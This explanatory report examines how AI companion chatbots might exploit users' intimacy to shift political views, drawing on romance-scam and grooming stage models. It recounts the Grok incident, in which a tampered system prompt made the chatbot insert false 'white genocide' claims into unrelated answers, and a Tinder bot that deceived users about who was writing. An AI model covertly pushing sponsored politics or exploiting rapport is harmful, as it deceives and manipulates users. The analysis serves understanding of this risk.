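# How conversational AI could exploit intimacy and rapport to shift users' political views

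## What would it mean for a chatbot to use closeness to change political views?

An AI companion is a chatbot that someone uses for friendship, romance or emotional support. Replika and Character.AI sell products for this purpose, and people also use general assistants such as ChatGPT this way. The conversations can go on for months or years, and some users develop rapport with the chatbot, meaning that they feel liked, understood and at ease with it. Romance scammers have long used rapport to get money out of people. Someone might also be able to use people's rapport with a chatbot to change their political views.

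Suppose a woman has talked to the same companion chatbot most evenings since her divorce. Its replies refer back to her ex-husband, her sister's illness and her trouble at work. One evening she complains about her rent. She has no firm view on rent control. The chatbot sympathizes, then argues against rent control, and it returns to the subject the following week. She has no reason to suspect that it is trying to persuade her.

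Whether a chatbot is misusing closeness depends on who put the political argument into the conversation, and on whether months of confiding make the user more likely to accept it. E-International Relations' *AI Companions and the Threat of Weaponized Synthetic Intimacy* describes a hypothetical Russian-made companion that offers mental health support while gently presenting the war in Ukraine as a defence against NATO. The essay's best point is that nobody else sees a one-to-one chat, whereas journalists and researchers can find and answer propaganda on social media because it is public. But the essay is a forecast and offers no case in which this has happened.

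### What makes it the same companion every evening

A language model on its own takes in text and produces a continuation, and it keeps nothing from one conversation to the next. It seems like one steady character because software adds the right text to its input each time. That text includes a persona, which describes the character's name, temperament and way of talking. It also includes memory, which consists of past messages, or notes on them, that the software stores and brings back when they seem relevant. The system prompt contains the operator's standing instructions, often including the persona, and the user normally never sees it. So when the woman types that he called again, the model also receives a note about the divorce, and the reply reads as if an old friend had written it.

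Users have some control over how a chatbot treats them. *The Rise of AI Companions* (Imagining the Digital Future Center, 2026), a US survey from Elon University, found that 28% of companion users had told their chatbot how to treat them, 19% had named it and 16% had customised its personality. But in the UK, 75% of people who use chatbots at least weekly do not change the default tone, according to *Large Language Models in the UK* (Enock and Margetts, 2026).

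Other people write many of the personas. Character.AI lets users build characters for one another. Qian, Izumikawa and colleagues (2025) scanned 110 companion platforms for *Mapping the Parasocial AI Market* and found that some pay the creators of popular characters according to measures such as message count. The company stores the chatbot's memory on its servers, regardless of what the user can see or delete. Qian and colleagues also read the terms of 17 of the companion services most popular in the UK. One had no terms or privacy policy, and 14 of the other 16 claimed broad rights over what users write, which can include private conversations.

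The company can also adjust a chatbot's warmth without written instructions. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) made a chatbot warmer or colder by changing numbers inside the model as it ran. They adjusted its relationship-seeking behaviour, which consisted of displays of personality, humour and feeling, self-disclosure, and signs of interest in a bond with the user. They chose this method partly because participants could not easily undo it by telling the chatbot to behave differently. An operator with the same access to a model could do the same. The user can see only her own share of control over the chatbot, which is probably the smallest.

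### Four possible persuaders

The company that runs the app has the most direct way to influence users' political views. One new instruction in the system prompt would reach every user at once, and each would read the result in the voice of their own companion. In a crude example from 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, inserted political claims into answers about unrelated topics. Users of a company's app know that they are talking to software, and usually know whose it is, so if the company hides a political aim, it deceives them only about its motive.

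A campaign, a lobby or a government could instead build a character on somebody else's platform, or pay a creator whose character already has a following. The user still knows that the character is a bot, but she may not know who wrote it and will not know who paid. Here too the deception concerns motive, because the sponsor is hidden, roughly as in an unlabelled advertisement.

When an outsider's bot poses as a human being, the target believes that a person with a name, a face and a history is writing the messages. The bot's operator is deceiving the target about identity, and nearly always about motive as well, which makes this the case closest to a romance scam. A reliable label saying "this is an AI" would expose the lie at once. The label would have much less effect with an ordinary companion, because the user already knows it is an AI. Bennett School's *AI companions are breaking hearts.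 Policy hasn't noticed* (2025) makes this point, and cites a Reddit user who knows that their partner is an AI and does not doubt that the relationship is real.

Finally, a model can pick up a political lean that nobody intended, either from the text it learned from or from the preferences of the people who rated its answers during training. The E-International Relations essay holds that models follow the outlook of their home countries. It says that American models, when asked why America supports Israel, cite shared democratic values, while European models cite arms sales and Chinese models cite a wish for global dominance. These are illustrations, and the essay reports no measurements to support them. When the lean is unintended, nobody is deceiving the user about identity or motive, though she may wrongly assume that the answers are neutral.

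Flattery complicates this last case. In the Elon University survey, 35% of companion users said their chatbot sometimes agrees with them too much. A chatbot that agrees with everyone would harden the opinions people already hold, which is a political effect but does little to convert anyone. If a user starts out opposed to the chatbot's political lean, flattery would work against that lean.

### When persuasion becomes manipulation

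Persuasion is changing what someone thinks or does through communication, and it is not wrong in itself. Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people, pressuring them or exploiting their weaknesses, so that they cannot weigh it properly.

If a woman asks a chatbot for the case against rent control and gets an accurate one, that is persuasion, whether or not she changes her mind. If a landlords' association secretly paid for the argument, it is manipulation even when every sentence is true, because she would have given the argument less weight had she known who paid for it. It is also manipulation if the chatbot turns cold whenever she disagrees, or if someone has set it to raise politics on the nights when she is most miserable.

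Rapport is harder to classify as fair or unfair influence. It is reasonable to trust a source that has served you well, and 71% of the companion users in the Elon University survey said that AI gives them good advice. But good advice about a divorce is weak evidence of good judgement about housing policy. Qian and colleagues add that a chatbot's simulated give-and-take can leave users feeling that they owe something in return, such as time or money. Users might also feel that they owe it agreement.

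People constantly pick up political views from husbands, sisters and colleagues, and few would call it manipulation. That seems right, and it counts against treating closeness as manipulative in itself. It is a weaker defence of a chatbot with a hidden sponsor, because a sister argues for her own beliefs and does not hold the same conversation with a million other people on a client's behalf.

Whether the user can see the argument coming also matters. In overt persuasion, the chatbot argues its side in a conversation openly devoted to the issue. In covert persuasion, it slips arguments into conversations about other things without telling the user, as in the rent example, so the user cannot brace for them in the same way.

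### How to read the size of an effect

Political attitudes include how strongly people support a policy or how warmly they feel about a party, while political behaviour includes voting, donating and protesting. Persuasion experiments mostly measure attitudes, because researchers can ask for a rating minutes after a chat but cannot observe how people vote.

In a hypothetical experiment, 1,000 people rate their support for rent control from 0 to 100. Half of them, chosen at random, first talk to a chatbot that argues against it. Those who talked to the chatbot average 56 and the rest average 60, so the effect is 4 percentage points (pp). A percentage point here means either one step on a 0-to-100 scale or a difference of one between two percentages, so a fall from 50% to 46% in the share of people who back the policy is also 4 pp.

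Whether 4 pp is a lot depends on how much people's answers varied to begin with, which the standard deviation (SD) measures. If the SD is 20 points and the answers follow a bell curve, about two thirds of people are within 20 points of the average, and the chatbot's effect is 4 divided by 20, or 0.2 SD. If another team finds a shift of 0.3 on a seven-point scale with an SD of 1.5, that is also 0.2 SD, so the two results are comparable even though the scales differ.

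An average also doesn't show who moved. An average shift of four points could mean that everybody shifted slightly, or that one person in ten shifted by 40 points while the rest didn't move. And somebody who goes from 60 to 56 still supports rent control and would presumably vote the same way in a referendum, but somebody who goes from 52 to 48 might vote differently.

### How many people have a companion

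Kirk and colleagues surveyed 2,026 UK adults before their trial of friendlier and colder chatbots. They found that 33% had turned to an AI for company, social contact or emotional support at least once in the previous twelve months, with 8% doing so weekly and 4% daily. Most used general-purpose assistants like ChatGPT for this (68%), and only 5% had used a product designed for companionship.

Newer surveys give figures from a few per cent to a third, largely because they ask different questions. Enock and Margetts surveyed 2,002 UK adults in December 2025 and found that 20% had tried a companion platform such as Replika, far above the 5%, though nearly a third of those had done so only once or twice. Their respondents also seem unusually likely to use AI. 93% had used a chatbot, while *Passive social media use, AI companionship, and online side hustles* (2026), from the British communications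 regulator Ofcom, puts current use of AI tools at 54% of UK adults. Ofcom recruited partly face to face, so its sample is probably closer to the whole population. In its survey, 12% of AI users, or between 6% and 7% of all adults, used the tools for conversation. In a smaller UK survey of 750 people, described in the Bennett School post, nearly one in 20 relied on AI for emotional support. A third of British adults may have tried this, but the share who do so regularly seems closer to one in 12 or one in 20.

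The American numbers vary in the same way. In February 2026, 10% of US adults said they used chatbots for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship, according to Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026). The shares were 20% and 7% among adults under 30, but 2% and 1% among those over 65, according to Pew's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026). The Elon University survey of May 2026 found a share of 27% among adult internet users, but it counted anyone who had used a chatbot for amusement or personal advice. About a fifth of that group had turned to AI when lonely, which is 5% or 6% of internet users and close to Pew's 4% for companionship.

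Teenagers and young adults report more use of AI as a companion. The polling company Gallup surveyed over 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries and found that 33% had used AI this way (Gault, 2026, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*). In most countries, they were more likely to rate the companionship as middling than as good or bad. Those who had used AI as a companion were lonelier on average, but Gallup could not tell whether loneliness had led them to do so.

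Much less is known about how many of these people talk politics with a companion. In the Elon University survey, 11% of companion users, or about 3% of American adults online, had used AI to explore who or what to vote for. Among the same companion users, 39% had told AI things they would not tell other people. It is unclear how many had done both.

Enock and Margetts found that 63% of the people they asked trusted chatbots at least somewhat for information about elections, a larger share than trusted newspapers and television. Only 38% trusted them on personal relationships. Many people seem ready to believe a chatbot about politics without having confided in it, which fits poorly with the idea that chatbots earn political trust through intimacy.

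### From first contact to a changed view

For closeness to a chatbot to change someone's political views, four things have to happen in order. The person starts talking to the chatbot and keeps doing so. They become attached to it. They then encounter political content through it. Finally, their views change more than they would have without the attachment.

The sequence can stop at any step. In the Elon University survey, 53% of companion users did not regard their AI as a friend. Others may be devoted to a companion but never mention politics to it, or may hear its argument and disagree.

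The idea that closeness comes first and the demand later comes from research on crime. Grooming means building trust and dependence to exploit them later. In romance-baiting, also known as pig butchering, a scammer builds a relationship with the victim over weeks and then steers them into a fake investment. Researchers describe both with stage models, which break a crime or a relationship into steps that each prepare for the next. The steps in romance-baiting are contact, trust-building and extraction, which some papers call hook, line and sinker.

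Closeness could help a chatbot change political views in two ways. It could keep people talking, so that they encounter more arguments, or it could make each argument more convincing. If it only keeps people talking, each argument would have been just as persuasive coming from a stranger. To distinguish the two effects, researchers have to present the same case through a warm chatbot and a cold one, and randomly assign people to each. Without random assignment, any difference might only show that people who grow attached to chatbots were easier to persuade in the first place.

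## How do romance scammers and groomers get from first contact to a demand?

Most of what researchers know about romance scams comes from victims. For *The Scammers Persuasive Techniques Model*, Whitty (2013) interviewed 20 people who had been deceived by criminals in fake online relationships. Sixteen had lost between £300 and £240,000, and the other four had lost no money but still considered themselves victims. The relationships had lasted from a couple of months to three years, and most interviews took three to five hours. Whitty used these accounts to build a stage model that later research on romance fraud has used more than any other.

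### Whitty's seven stages

In the first stage, before any contact, every interviewee was hoping to find an ideal partner, so they read strangers' profiles with that in mind. In the second stage, the scammer supplies a profile that seems to fit. Some profiles contained little more than an attractive photograph, a job and a few interests, but readers imagined the rest, and that was enough to start a conversation.

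Grooming is the third stage. The scammer claims to be abroad, which explains why they cannot meet. Genuine online daters usually meet within weeks and find out whether the person matches the profile. The scammer and victim write to each other instead, often every morning and evening, and the victim confides fears and secrets that nobody else has heard. Whitty draws on the communication researcher Joseph Walther, who argued that people can become closer in writing than in person, because the writer chooses what to show and the reader idealises the rest. Victims also reread old messages, which renews their effect. By the end of this stage the victim trusts the scammer, has arranged the day around the messages and believes they have a future together to lose. The scammer may then ask for a small gift, to see whether the victim will comply.

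In the fourth stage, which Whitty calls the sting, the scammer asks for money. Most scammers began with small sums, a method salespeople call the foot in the door. Someone who has agreed to a small request tends to agree to a bigger one, partly to stay consistent. Other scammers went straight to an emergency, which left the victim no time to check the story. One woman received no requests during a month of grooming, then sent over £90,000 in a weekend. If the victim refuses, the scammer often goes back to grooming and tries again later.

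In the fifth stage, the scammer keeps the payments coming through new emergencies or a stream of small requests. If the victim has refused a large sum, the scammer may ask for a smaller one, which looks reasonable by comparison. A few cases had a sixth stage, in which the scammer persuaded a victim who had no money left to perform sexual acts in front of a webcam.

The seventh stage is re-victimisation. Most of the victims who learned of the fraud from the police went back to the same scammer or fell for a new one. Some heard from a supposed police officer who offered to recover their money for a fee. Others heard from the scammer, who admitted the fraud but claimed to have fallen in love with them during it. That confession only makes sense as a tactic if the attachment from the third stage can outlast the victim's belief that the person is real.

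One man broke off with a scammer after two weeks, when the scammer mentioned a business trip to Nigeria and asked for money. As the man talked to Whitty, it became clear that a second scammer was still deceiving him. The second scammer had waited more than a year before asking for anything, and the man believed the relationship was genuine. Whitty concludes that knowing about the scam does not always explain why someone escapes it, and that the more skilfully a criminal grooms people, the more likely they are to be taken in.

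*Anatomy of the Online Dating Romance Scam* (Whitty, 2015) divides the scam into five stages: the profile, the grooming, the sting, sexual abuse and the revelation that it was all a fraud. It draws on the same 20 interviews, along with 200 posts from a support website and an interview with an officer from the UK's Serious Organised Crime Agency. Although it was published later, this model is older than the seven-stage one. It starts with what the criminal does, whereas the seven-stage model starts with what the victim wants, and it treats a return to the scam as a possible "second wave" after the end.

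The five-stage version gives more detail about how the money moves. On the most common route, scammers started with small requests and built up to a crisis. Some scammers opened with the crisis, and some asked for less money when the victim refused. On the fourth route there was no crisis, and the victim kept sending small amounts, often for a couple of years. So a crisis is common, but a scammer who has enough trust can do without one.

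### Why people kept paying

Whitty took her list of decision errors from earlier work on other kinds of mass fraud, which held that scammers create situations in which people judge badly. Most of the errors on the list fitted romance scams too. The invented partner was typically someone with authority, such as a general or a successful businessman, and invented lawyers, doctors and diplomats vouched for the story. Many requests relied on most people's sense that they ought to help a sick child or pay an urgent hospital bill. Deadlines made it hard to think. Victims were also in love, or close to it, and those who had already paid a lot felt that a little more would finally get them what they had paid for, which was usually the relationship. Gifts from the scammer, which are supposed to make people feel indebted, played a part in only a couple of cases.

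Whitty added to these the near-win effect, from gambling research. A gambler whose slot machine shows three lemons and an orange has won nothing, but feels close to winning and keeps playing. In the scam, the victim pays for a plane ticket and prepares for the visit, then hears that there has been an accident on the way to the airport. One woman dressed up and went to meet the flight anyway. After such a near miss, the next payment looks like the last one needed. Whitty inferred this effect from the stories people told her and did not test it, but it explains why repeated disappointment did not put people off.

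The victims Whitty interviewed often asked for evidence, which counts against the popular explanation that strong emotion stops victims from thinking. The scammers responded with forged boarding passes and official letters. One woman asked why an American general would fly from Iraq to Amsterdam on a Nigerian airline, received an explanation involving an ambassador, and carried on. Most of the interviewees had also heard from a friend or relative that it was a scam. Whitty attributes their behaviour to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding two conflicting beliefs. People can relieve it by explaining away whichever belief they would rather not hold, and these victims thought hard to do so.

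### Romance-baiting offers an opportunity

In the scams that Whitty studied, the victim usually pays to rescue or reach a partner, whereas in romance-baiting the victim pays to get richer, ideally together with the partner. Asyalı, Frank and Hölzmer (2026), in *Fake it till you make it*, studied romance-baiting through the criminals' own training manuals. They collected 42 manuals, nearly all in Chinese, from Telegram channels and analysed 26, stopping when further manuals added no new tactics.

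The scam has three stages, contact, trust-building and extraction, which the criminals call hunting, raising and killing. (INTERPOL, the international police organisation, has asked people to drop the related term "pig butchering" because it harms victims.) In the contact stage, scammers find people through bought databases, social media or dating apps, approach them with a character designed to appeal to them, and check whether they have money. The trust-building stage is the longest, with weeks or months of steady attention and occasional signs that the scammer is making money from investments. If the target does not want a romance, the manuals recommend talking about children and family life instead, so the method requires closeness but not necessarily love. In the extraction stage, the victim puts a small sum into a fake trading platform and can withdraw a "profit". The sums grow until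 the withdrawals stop working.

Asyalı and colleagues matched the tactics to seven theories from psychology and communication research and assigned each theory to the stage it fits best.

Two theories apply to the contact stage. Impression management theory holds that people adjust how they present themselves to suit their audience, as a scammer does by inventing a character. Social penetration theory holds that people become close by telling each other facts about themselves, superficial ones first and private ones later. The scammer imitates this exchange and learns the target's circumstances in the process.

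Three theories of relationships fit the trust-building stage. According to attachment theory, people bond with someone who is reliably available and responsive. Robert Sternberg's triangular theory divides love into intimacy, passion and commitment, and the manuals contain advice on imitating all three. In interdependence theory, partners' plans become entangled over time, so leaving becomes harder. Scammers therefore talk about a future house or car, which also prepares the victim for a request for money, because an investment can then look like a step towards a plan the victim already shares.

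In the extraction stage, the emphasis moves to motivation. According to Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of needs, people who feel safe and loved go on to want esteem and personal growth, and scammers present investing as a way to get both. According to self-determination theory, people commit to things when they feel free, capable and connected to others. The early withdrawals make victims feel capable, and the manuals tell scammers to stress that every decision belongs to the victim. Asyalı and colleagues don't apply attachment theory to this stage because they think the bond has already served its purpose and a sense of partnership is enough.

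The mapping may be too neat. The team started with 38 theories and narrowed them to seven through discussion, and another team might have kept a different seven. A few manuals refer to Maslow or compare conversation to peeling an onion, the standard image for social penetration theory, so some of the links are more than the researchers' own interpretation. But a manual records only what somebody told scammers to do, not whether they did it or whether it worked for the reasons the theories give.

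### Child sexual grooming

Whitty called her third stage "grooming" because it reminded her of how sex offenders prepare children for abuse. Researchers have also developed stage models for those offenders. In *Validation of the Sexual Grooming Model of Child Sexual Abusers*, Winters, Jeglic and Kaylor (2020) checked a five-stage model of in-person abuse. The abuser selects a child, gains access to the child and isolates them, builds trust, gets the child used to sexual talk and touch, and, after the abuse, tries to keep the child silent so that it can continue.

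The team listed 77 behaviours from 51 articles and books, and asked 18 experts to rate each one's relevance to grooming from 1 to 4. They kept the 42 behaviours that at least 78% of the experts rated 3 or 4. For each of the five stages, 16 or 17 of the 18 experts supported including it. The experts evidently think grooming looks kind, since all 18 accepted affection and attention as grooming behaviours, but only three accepted physical force. Threats that the child would lose a relationship or break up the family did pass, as behaviour that follows the abuse.

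"Validation" here means that experts agreed these behaviours belong to the idea of grooming, not that the behaviours were found in real cases. The team had recruited the experts from researchers whose publications supplied the list. Winters and colleagues admit that this could be circular, but point out that the experts rejected nearly half the items. In *The Sexual Grooming Scale–Victim Version*, Winters and Jeglic (2021) then turned the model into a questionnaire and tried it with 115 adult survivors, which showed that such a measure was feasible.

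The linguist Nuria Lorenzo-Dus and colleagues have studied the language abusers use in online grooming. In his preface to Carter's *The Language of Romance Crimes* (2024), Tim Grant sees direct parallels between their findings on child abuse and the way romance fraudsters write, although he also notes differences.

### The steps that recur

Seven steps appear in all three kinds of crime, though the models divide them up differently.

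| Step | Romance scam (Whitty) | Romance-baiting (Asyalı and colleagues) | Child sexual grooming (Winters and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selecting a target | People hoping for a partner; lists of past victims | Bought databases; screening for money | Children who seem lonely, trusting or unsupervised |
| Gaining access | Dating profile | Dating apps and social media | Youth organisations; winning over the family |
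| Building trust | Daily messages, confiding, declarations of love | Steady attention, shared plans | Attention, affection, privileges |
| Isolating | Contact so absorbing that it crowds out other people | Move to private messaging | Time alone with the child, away from family and friends |
| Testing compliance | A small gift | A small favour, then a small investment | Minor breaches of normal boundaries |
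| Escalating | Larger sums, emergencies | Larger investments | Increasing sexual talk and contact |
| Keeping control | New emergencies, threats to leave | A shared financial future, fear of missing out | Secrecy, affection, blame |

In every case trust comes before the main demand. Isolation is a named stage only in the model of child abuse, where the offender has to get the child away from other adults. Scam victims did much of the isolating themselves, losing interest in other people as the relationship absorbed them. Testing is not a separate stage in any of the models. Whitty puts it at the end of grooming, and in child abuse it is hard to separate from escalation, because each boundary violation that meets no protest also prepares for the next one.

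The three crimes follow the same sequence, but they differ in how serious they are and in how able their victims are to refuse. An adult is free to send money to a lover, and a romance scam is fraud because the scammer lies about who they are. A child cannot consent to sex with an adult, even one who tells the truth about who they are.

### How scammers keep control without causing alarm

Carter studied the messages themselves rather than interviews, which depend on memory, or manuals, which describe what managers hoped would happen. She used 71 extracts from 30 romance frauds to trace the path from first contact, through the turn to the subject of money, to requests and sometimes blackmail. One couple had exchanged over 88,000 messages in eleven months. Nearly all of those messages have to pass for ordinary courtship, because a victim who becomes alarmed can stop replying.

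The scammers often presented themselves as the vulnerable party, saying they were new to online dating, recently betrayed, or widowed with a child. This made them look harmless and made the victim feel responsible for them. In one exchange, a woman asked to take things slowly. The man agreed and added that he hoped she wouldn't hurt his feelings. She had set a limit to protect herself, and his reply, though a perfectly normal thing to say, turned the conversation to her duty to protect him.

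Some scammers brought up fraud themselves, for instance by warning the victim about dishonest people on the dating site. Such a warning presents the scammer as the victim's ally against a danger from other people.

Carter found that scammers lay much of the groundwork long before they ask for anything. Early on, the scammer describes an ideal partner who is loyal and supportive, and the victim takes it as a compliment. Later the conversation turns to how love involves risk and matters more than money, and how a couple's affairs are private. By the time the request comes, the victim has already gone along with the principles behind it, and the scammer can treat a refusal as a broken promise. The request may look like a loan or a joint venture. Sometimes the scammer only describes a problem and leaves the victim to offer the money, so that it feels like the victim's own idea.

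If the victim expresses doubts, the scammer acts disappointed and treats the victim's lack of trust as the problem. The scammer may also claim a sudden misfortune, which Carter calls "trauma bombing", so that the victim ends up comforting the scammer and drops the question. Scammers usually introduce urgency only once money is involved, since it would seem strange earlier. They make open threats last, when affection no longer gets them money, and use intimate pictures or personal details that the victim sent when the relationship still seemed loving.

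So the victim may never feel pressured. Carter compares this to coercive control in abusive relationships, where one partner gradually takes charge of the other's life through isolation, secrecy and blame. She also criticises public warnings about unexpected demands from strangers, because by the time scammers make a demand, the victim no longer thinks of them as strangers and may not notice the demand.

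Carter's evidence is good on how this control works but weaker on how distinctive it is to fraud. She chose the extracts as representative moments, and they all come from frauds. Honest people on dating sites also admit to old heartbreaks and say they want someone loyal. Without a comparable set of honest conversations, nobody can tell how strongly any one of these habits indicates fraud. For the blackmail cases, she relied on published correspondence that often omitted the victim's side.

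### What stage models cannot show

Whitty's two models are based on the same 20 interviewees, so they don't independently confirm each other. The interviewees were also looking back on relationships they now knew to be false. Winters and colleagues cite research on hindsight bias in child grooming, which found that once people learn that someone has committed abuse, they overestimate how well they could have predicted it. Scam victims and researchers may likewise find an orderly plan in events that were messier at the time.

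The research also covers a small part of the world. Lazarus, Whittaker and colleagues (2023), in *What do we know about online romance fraud studies?*, reviewed 26 studies from 2000 to 2021, and Whitty wrote or co-wrote nine of them. Apart from work in Malaysia, every study of victims used data from richer, mostly Western countries. Only three studies collected information directly from offenders, all in Ghana. The reviewers read only English-language work, which must explain some of this imbalance.

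Lazarus and colleagues criticise Whitty's model in particular. They argue that the process it describes closely resembles advance-fee fraud, in which people pay small sums in the hope of a large reward, and that Whitty overlooks the West African scholars who had studied that fraud for years. They also think she concentrates on individual psychology and pays too little attention to the social conditions that produce fraudsters. This last criticism seems fair, but it matters less for recognising a scam than for understanding why scams exist.

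Most of the manuals, by contrast, deal with Chinese targets. British victims and Chinese training manuals describe roughly the same order of events, which is probably the best evidence that the order is real. This agreement is not fully independent evidence, though, because Asyalı and colleagues took their three stages from earlier research and organised the manuals' contents around them.

The order is also loose. Whitty's scammers returned to grooming after a refusal, and some skipped the small requests. Winters and colleagues say that abusers may reverse stages, work on two at once or skip some, since a parent, for example, has no need to gain access. *Identification of Red Flag Child Sexual Grooming Behaviors*, which builds its definition on the same five stages, says only that an abuser "may" go through them. A model that allows so many exceptions is hard to prove wrong and a poor guide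 to what will happen next, so it works better as a list of things to look out for.

The biggest gap is the lack of data on failed attempts. Whitty included people who had lost no money, both in the interviews and among the support-site posts, but all of them had become involved enough to feel like victims. People who ignored the first message or got bored after a week do not appear. If 90% of victims had received a message every morning, but so had 90% of the people who walked away, the messages would have made no difference. To find out which steps matter, researchers would need records of every conversation a scammer started, including those that failed.

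## Does the scam pattern still fit when the aim is a political view?

In fraud, all seven recurring steps, from selecting a target to keeping control, are meant to lead to a payment. Someone trying to change a person's political views has a different goal, so some steps may work differently or be absent. The table lists each step's purpose in fraud, a hypothetical political counterpart, and the evidence that would reveal that counterpart.

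| Step | Purpose in fraud | Political counterpart | Evidence that it was happening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selecting a target | Finds people with money who want a relationship | Concentrating on users in marginal seats, or users with weak views | Instructions that treat users differently by location or opinion |
| Gaining access | Gets a stranger to reply | Launching a companion app, or paying for a character on another platform | Ownership or payment records that lead to a political sponsor |
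| Building trust | Makes a later story believable | Months of ordinary support before any politics | Chat logs in which politics appears only once the user is attached |
| Isolating | Keeps away people who would recognise the scam | Running down newspapers, friends or relatives who disagree | Logs that discourage other sources more than an unmodified chatbot does |
| Testing compliance | Identifies who will pay | Seeking agreement with a mild claim, or a signature on a petition | Small requests first, then different treatment for users who refuse |
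| Escalating | Increases the sums | Moving to stronger claims, or from opinions to donations and protests | Repeated surveys in which users' views move along with the claims |
| Keeping control | Stops the victim leaving or reporting | Repeating the arguments, and acting hurt when the user disagrees | Colder replies after disagreement; views that drift back once the user quits |

Most of this evidence would be in chat logs and system prompts, which the operator holds. Even complete logs could only prove an attempt to change users' views. To find out whether it worked, researchers would also need to compare these users' views with those of similar people who had used the same chatbot without the political content.

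### How a changed opinion differs from a payment

One of the women Whitty interviewed sent over £90,000 in a weekend. That pays a scammer for months of work and for many failures with other people. A campaign that spent months winning over one voter would gain only one vote, so it needs small shifts in a lot of people. If 40,000 people vote in a constituency, changing one vote in a hundred means 400 votes, which could decide a close seat but not a safe one.

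A scammer can drop everyone who doesn't respond and concentrate on the few who do, so the victims' stories in scam research describe unusually responsive people. An election campaign depends much more on the average user, who hardly appears in those stories. But some political aims require only a few people, such as a rich donor, an official willing to leak documents or someone prepared to commit violence. The scam pattern probably fits those aims better than it fits winning an election.

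When a scam ends in a bank transfer, there is a record of the date, amount and recipient. Investigators can work back from it through the messages, and a bank can try to block the transfer. A change of opinion leaves no such record. A woman who opposes rent control in December may not remember what she thought in March, and her friends, the news and her own rent may all have influenced her since. The operator also has trouble measuring the effect. A scammer learns from each payment which approach works, but someone running a political companion chatbot can't see how users vote. The chatbot could ask them, though, and people who confide in it might well answer honestly.

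Most fraud victims eventually find out that their money is gone, but someone who has changed her political view may simply think she is now right, and she has no reason to complain about a sponsor she has never heard of. One possible test is to tell her who paid for the argument and see whether she keeps the view. If she drops it, she had accepted it only because the sponsor was hidden. If she keeps it, she may have weighed the argument fairly, or she may be defending a companion she is fond of. Many romance scam victims relapsed after the police told them the truth, so disclosure doesn't reliably undo this kind of influence.

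The first contact differs too. Scammers need a false profile and an excuse for never meeting, but people usually seek out an AI companion knowing it is software. The company that runs the app can skip the deception that begins a romance scam, so users lose an early chance to notice that something is wrong. An outside group has less of an advantage, because it still has to get people to choose its character over thousands of others.

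### The case for the analogy

*AI Companions* (Manor, 2025), an article for the USC Center on Public Diplomacy, sets out much of the case that the scam pattern still fits. People who rely on a companion may start asking it about world events, so the operator can wait for them to raise the subject. Corrections published elsewhere don't reach a private chat. A user who hears that a foreign government is behind the companion has to believe this of something that helped her through a bad time. E-International Relations likewise argues that exposing a false claim would not be enough, because the user's relationship with the companion would also have to be undermined. The scam victims who explained away their friends' warnings had the same difficulty.

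Carter's work suggests a closer parallel, because scammers got their victims to accept general principles about love long before they asked for money. Political opinions also rest on broader beliefs, such as whether officials can be trusted or who is to blame for high rents. A chatbot could spend months encouraging those beliefs by sympathizing with the user, without mentioning any policy. When rent control came up, the user might reach the operator's preferred conclusion on their own, and no single message would look like propaganda.

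Manor and the E-International Relations essay support these claims with hypothetical examples, and extending Carter's findings to politics is also conjecture. But that extension doesn't require a dramatic change of mind, so it is more plausible than an account in which a chatbot converts people.

### The case against it

A scammer controls nearly all the information about the person they have invented. If a fake general says that he is stuck at an airport, the victim hears no other account. On rent control, a trusted AI companion is only one of several sources. The user also hears from newspapers, parties, neighbours and her landlord, and she may have held an opinion for years. The companion might have more influence on an obscure issue that nobody else mentions to her.

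Getting a political argument into the conversation is also a problem. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, point out that few users bring up any given political topic, and that a chatbot that raises one unprompted risks being noticed and used less. Romance scammers can bring up money whenever they like because the emergency that requires it is part of the story they tell. The political scientist Adam Berinsky calls this gap between persuading people in a laboratory and deciding an election the "delivery problem" and thinks nobody has solved it (MIT Political Science, *Adam Berinsky quoted in editorial by Thomas B. Edsall*).

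The case against the scam analogy seems stronger for elections and for issues people already argue about. It is weaker for slow changes in background beliefs, which don't require the chatbot to announce a topic, and for attempts to push a few devoted users to act.

### Grok and "white genocide"

On 14 May 2025, Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into its replies on X, whatever the subject, including in conversations about baseball and sinus treatments, according to Velez and colleagues. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) describes the claims as false. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) reports that the replies continued for a few hours. According to the same article, xAI said that someone had changed Grok's prompt without authorisation at about 3:15 that morning,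 directing it to give a specific response on a political topic.

Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reported that the change had bypassed xAI's review process. xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts and set up a 24-hour monitoring team. It had blamed an earlier incident, in February, on the same cause, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025).

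The Grok episode shows that someone with access to a system prompt can put a political message into many unrelated conversations within hours. It provides no evidence about the effect of closeness, because Grok was answering questions on a social network and hadn't built a relationship with the people asking. The replies were also public, so people could compare them and see that something was wrong. When one user asked about the obsession, Grok replied that its creators at xAI had instructed it to address the topic, SpaceDaily reported. A chatbot's account of its own instructions is often unreliable, but this one was consistent with what xAI later admitted. With a private companion, each user would have seen only their own conversation, and a subtler instruction might have lasted much longer.

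### The Tinder election bot

In the two days before the June 2017 UK general election, a chatbot contacted thousands of people aged 18 to 25 on the dating app Tinder and tried to get them to vote against the Conservatives. Two activists, Yara Rodrigues Fowler and Charlotte Goodman, designed it with two software engineers. Democracy Chronicles' *How the Tinder App Could Take Back the White House* (2017) reproduces part of their account. Volunteers lent the bot their profiles, for two hours at a time according to i-D's *there was a tinder election bot fanning the fire*. The bot made each volunteer appear to be in a closely contested constituency and swiped "yes" on everyone.

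When somebody swiped "yes" back, the bot asked how they planned to vote. Labour supporters, and others already backing the party best placed to beat the Conservatives, got a link to their polling station. The bot asked supporters of other progressive parties to consider voting tactically. People who were undecided or leaned right got a list of Labour policies or a criticism of the Conservatives. The volunteers could take over the conversation at any point, and some did.

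The bot deceived people about who was writing and where that person was. In The Express Tribune's *Tindering for votes* (2020), researcher Nick Monaco called the method "nefarious" and said that such accounts are hard to detect because a human runs them most of the time. But the bot went more or less straight from a match to politics without building trust first, so it resembled a canvasser posing as someone else more than a romance scammer.

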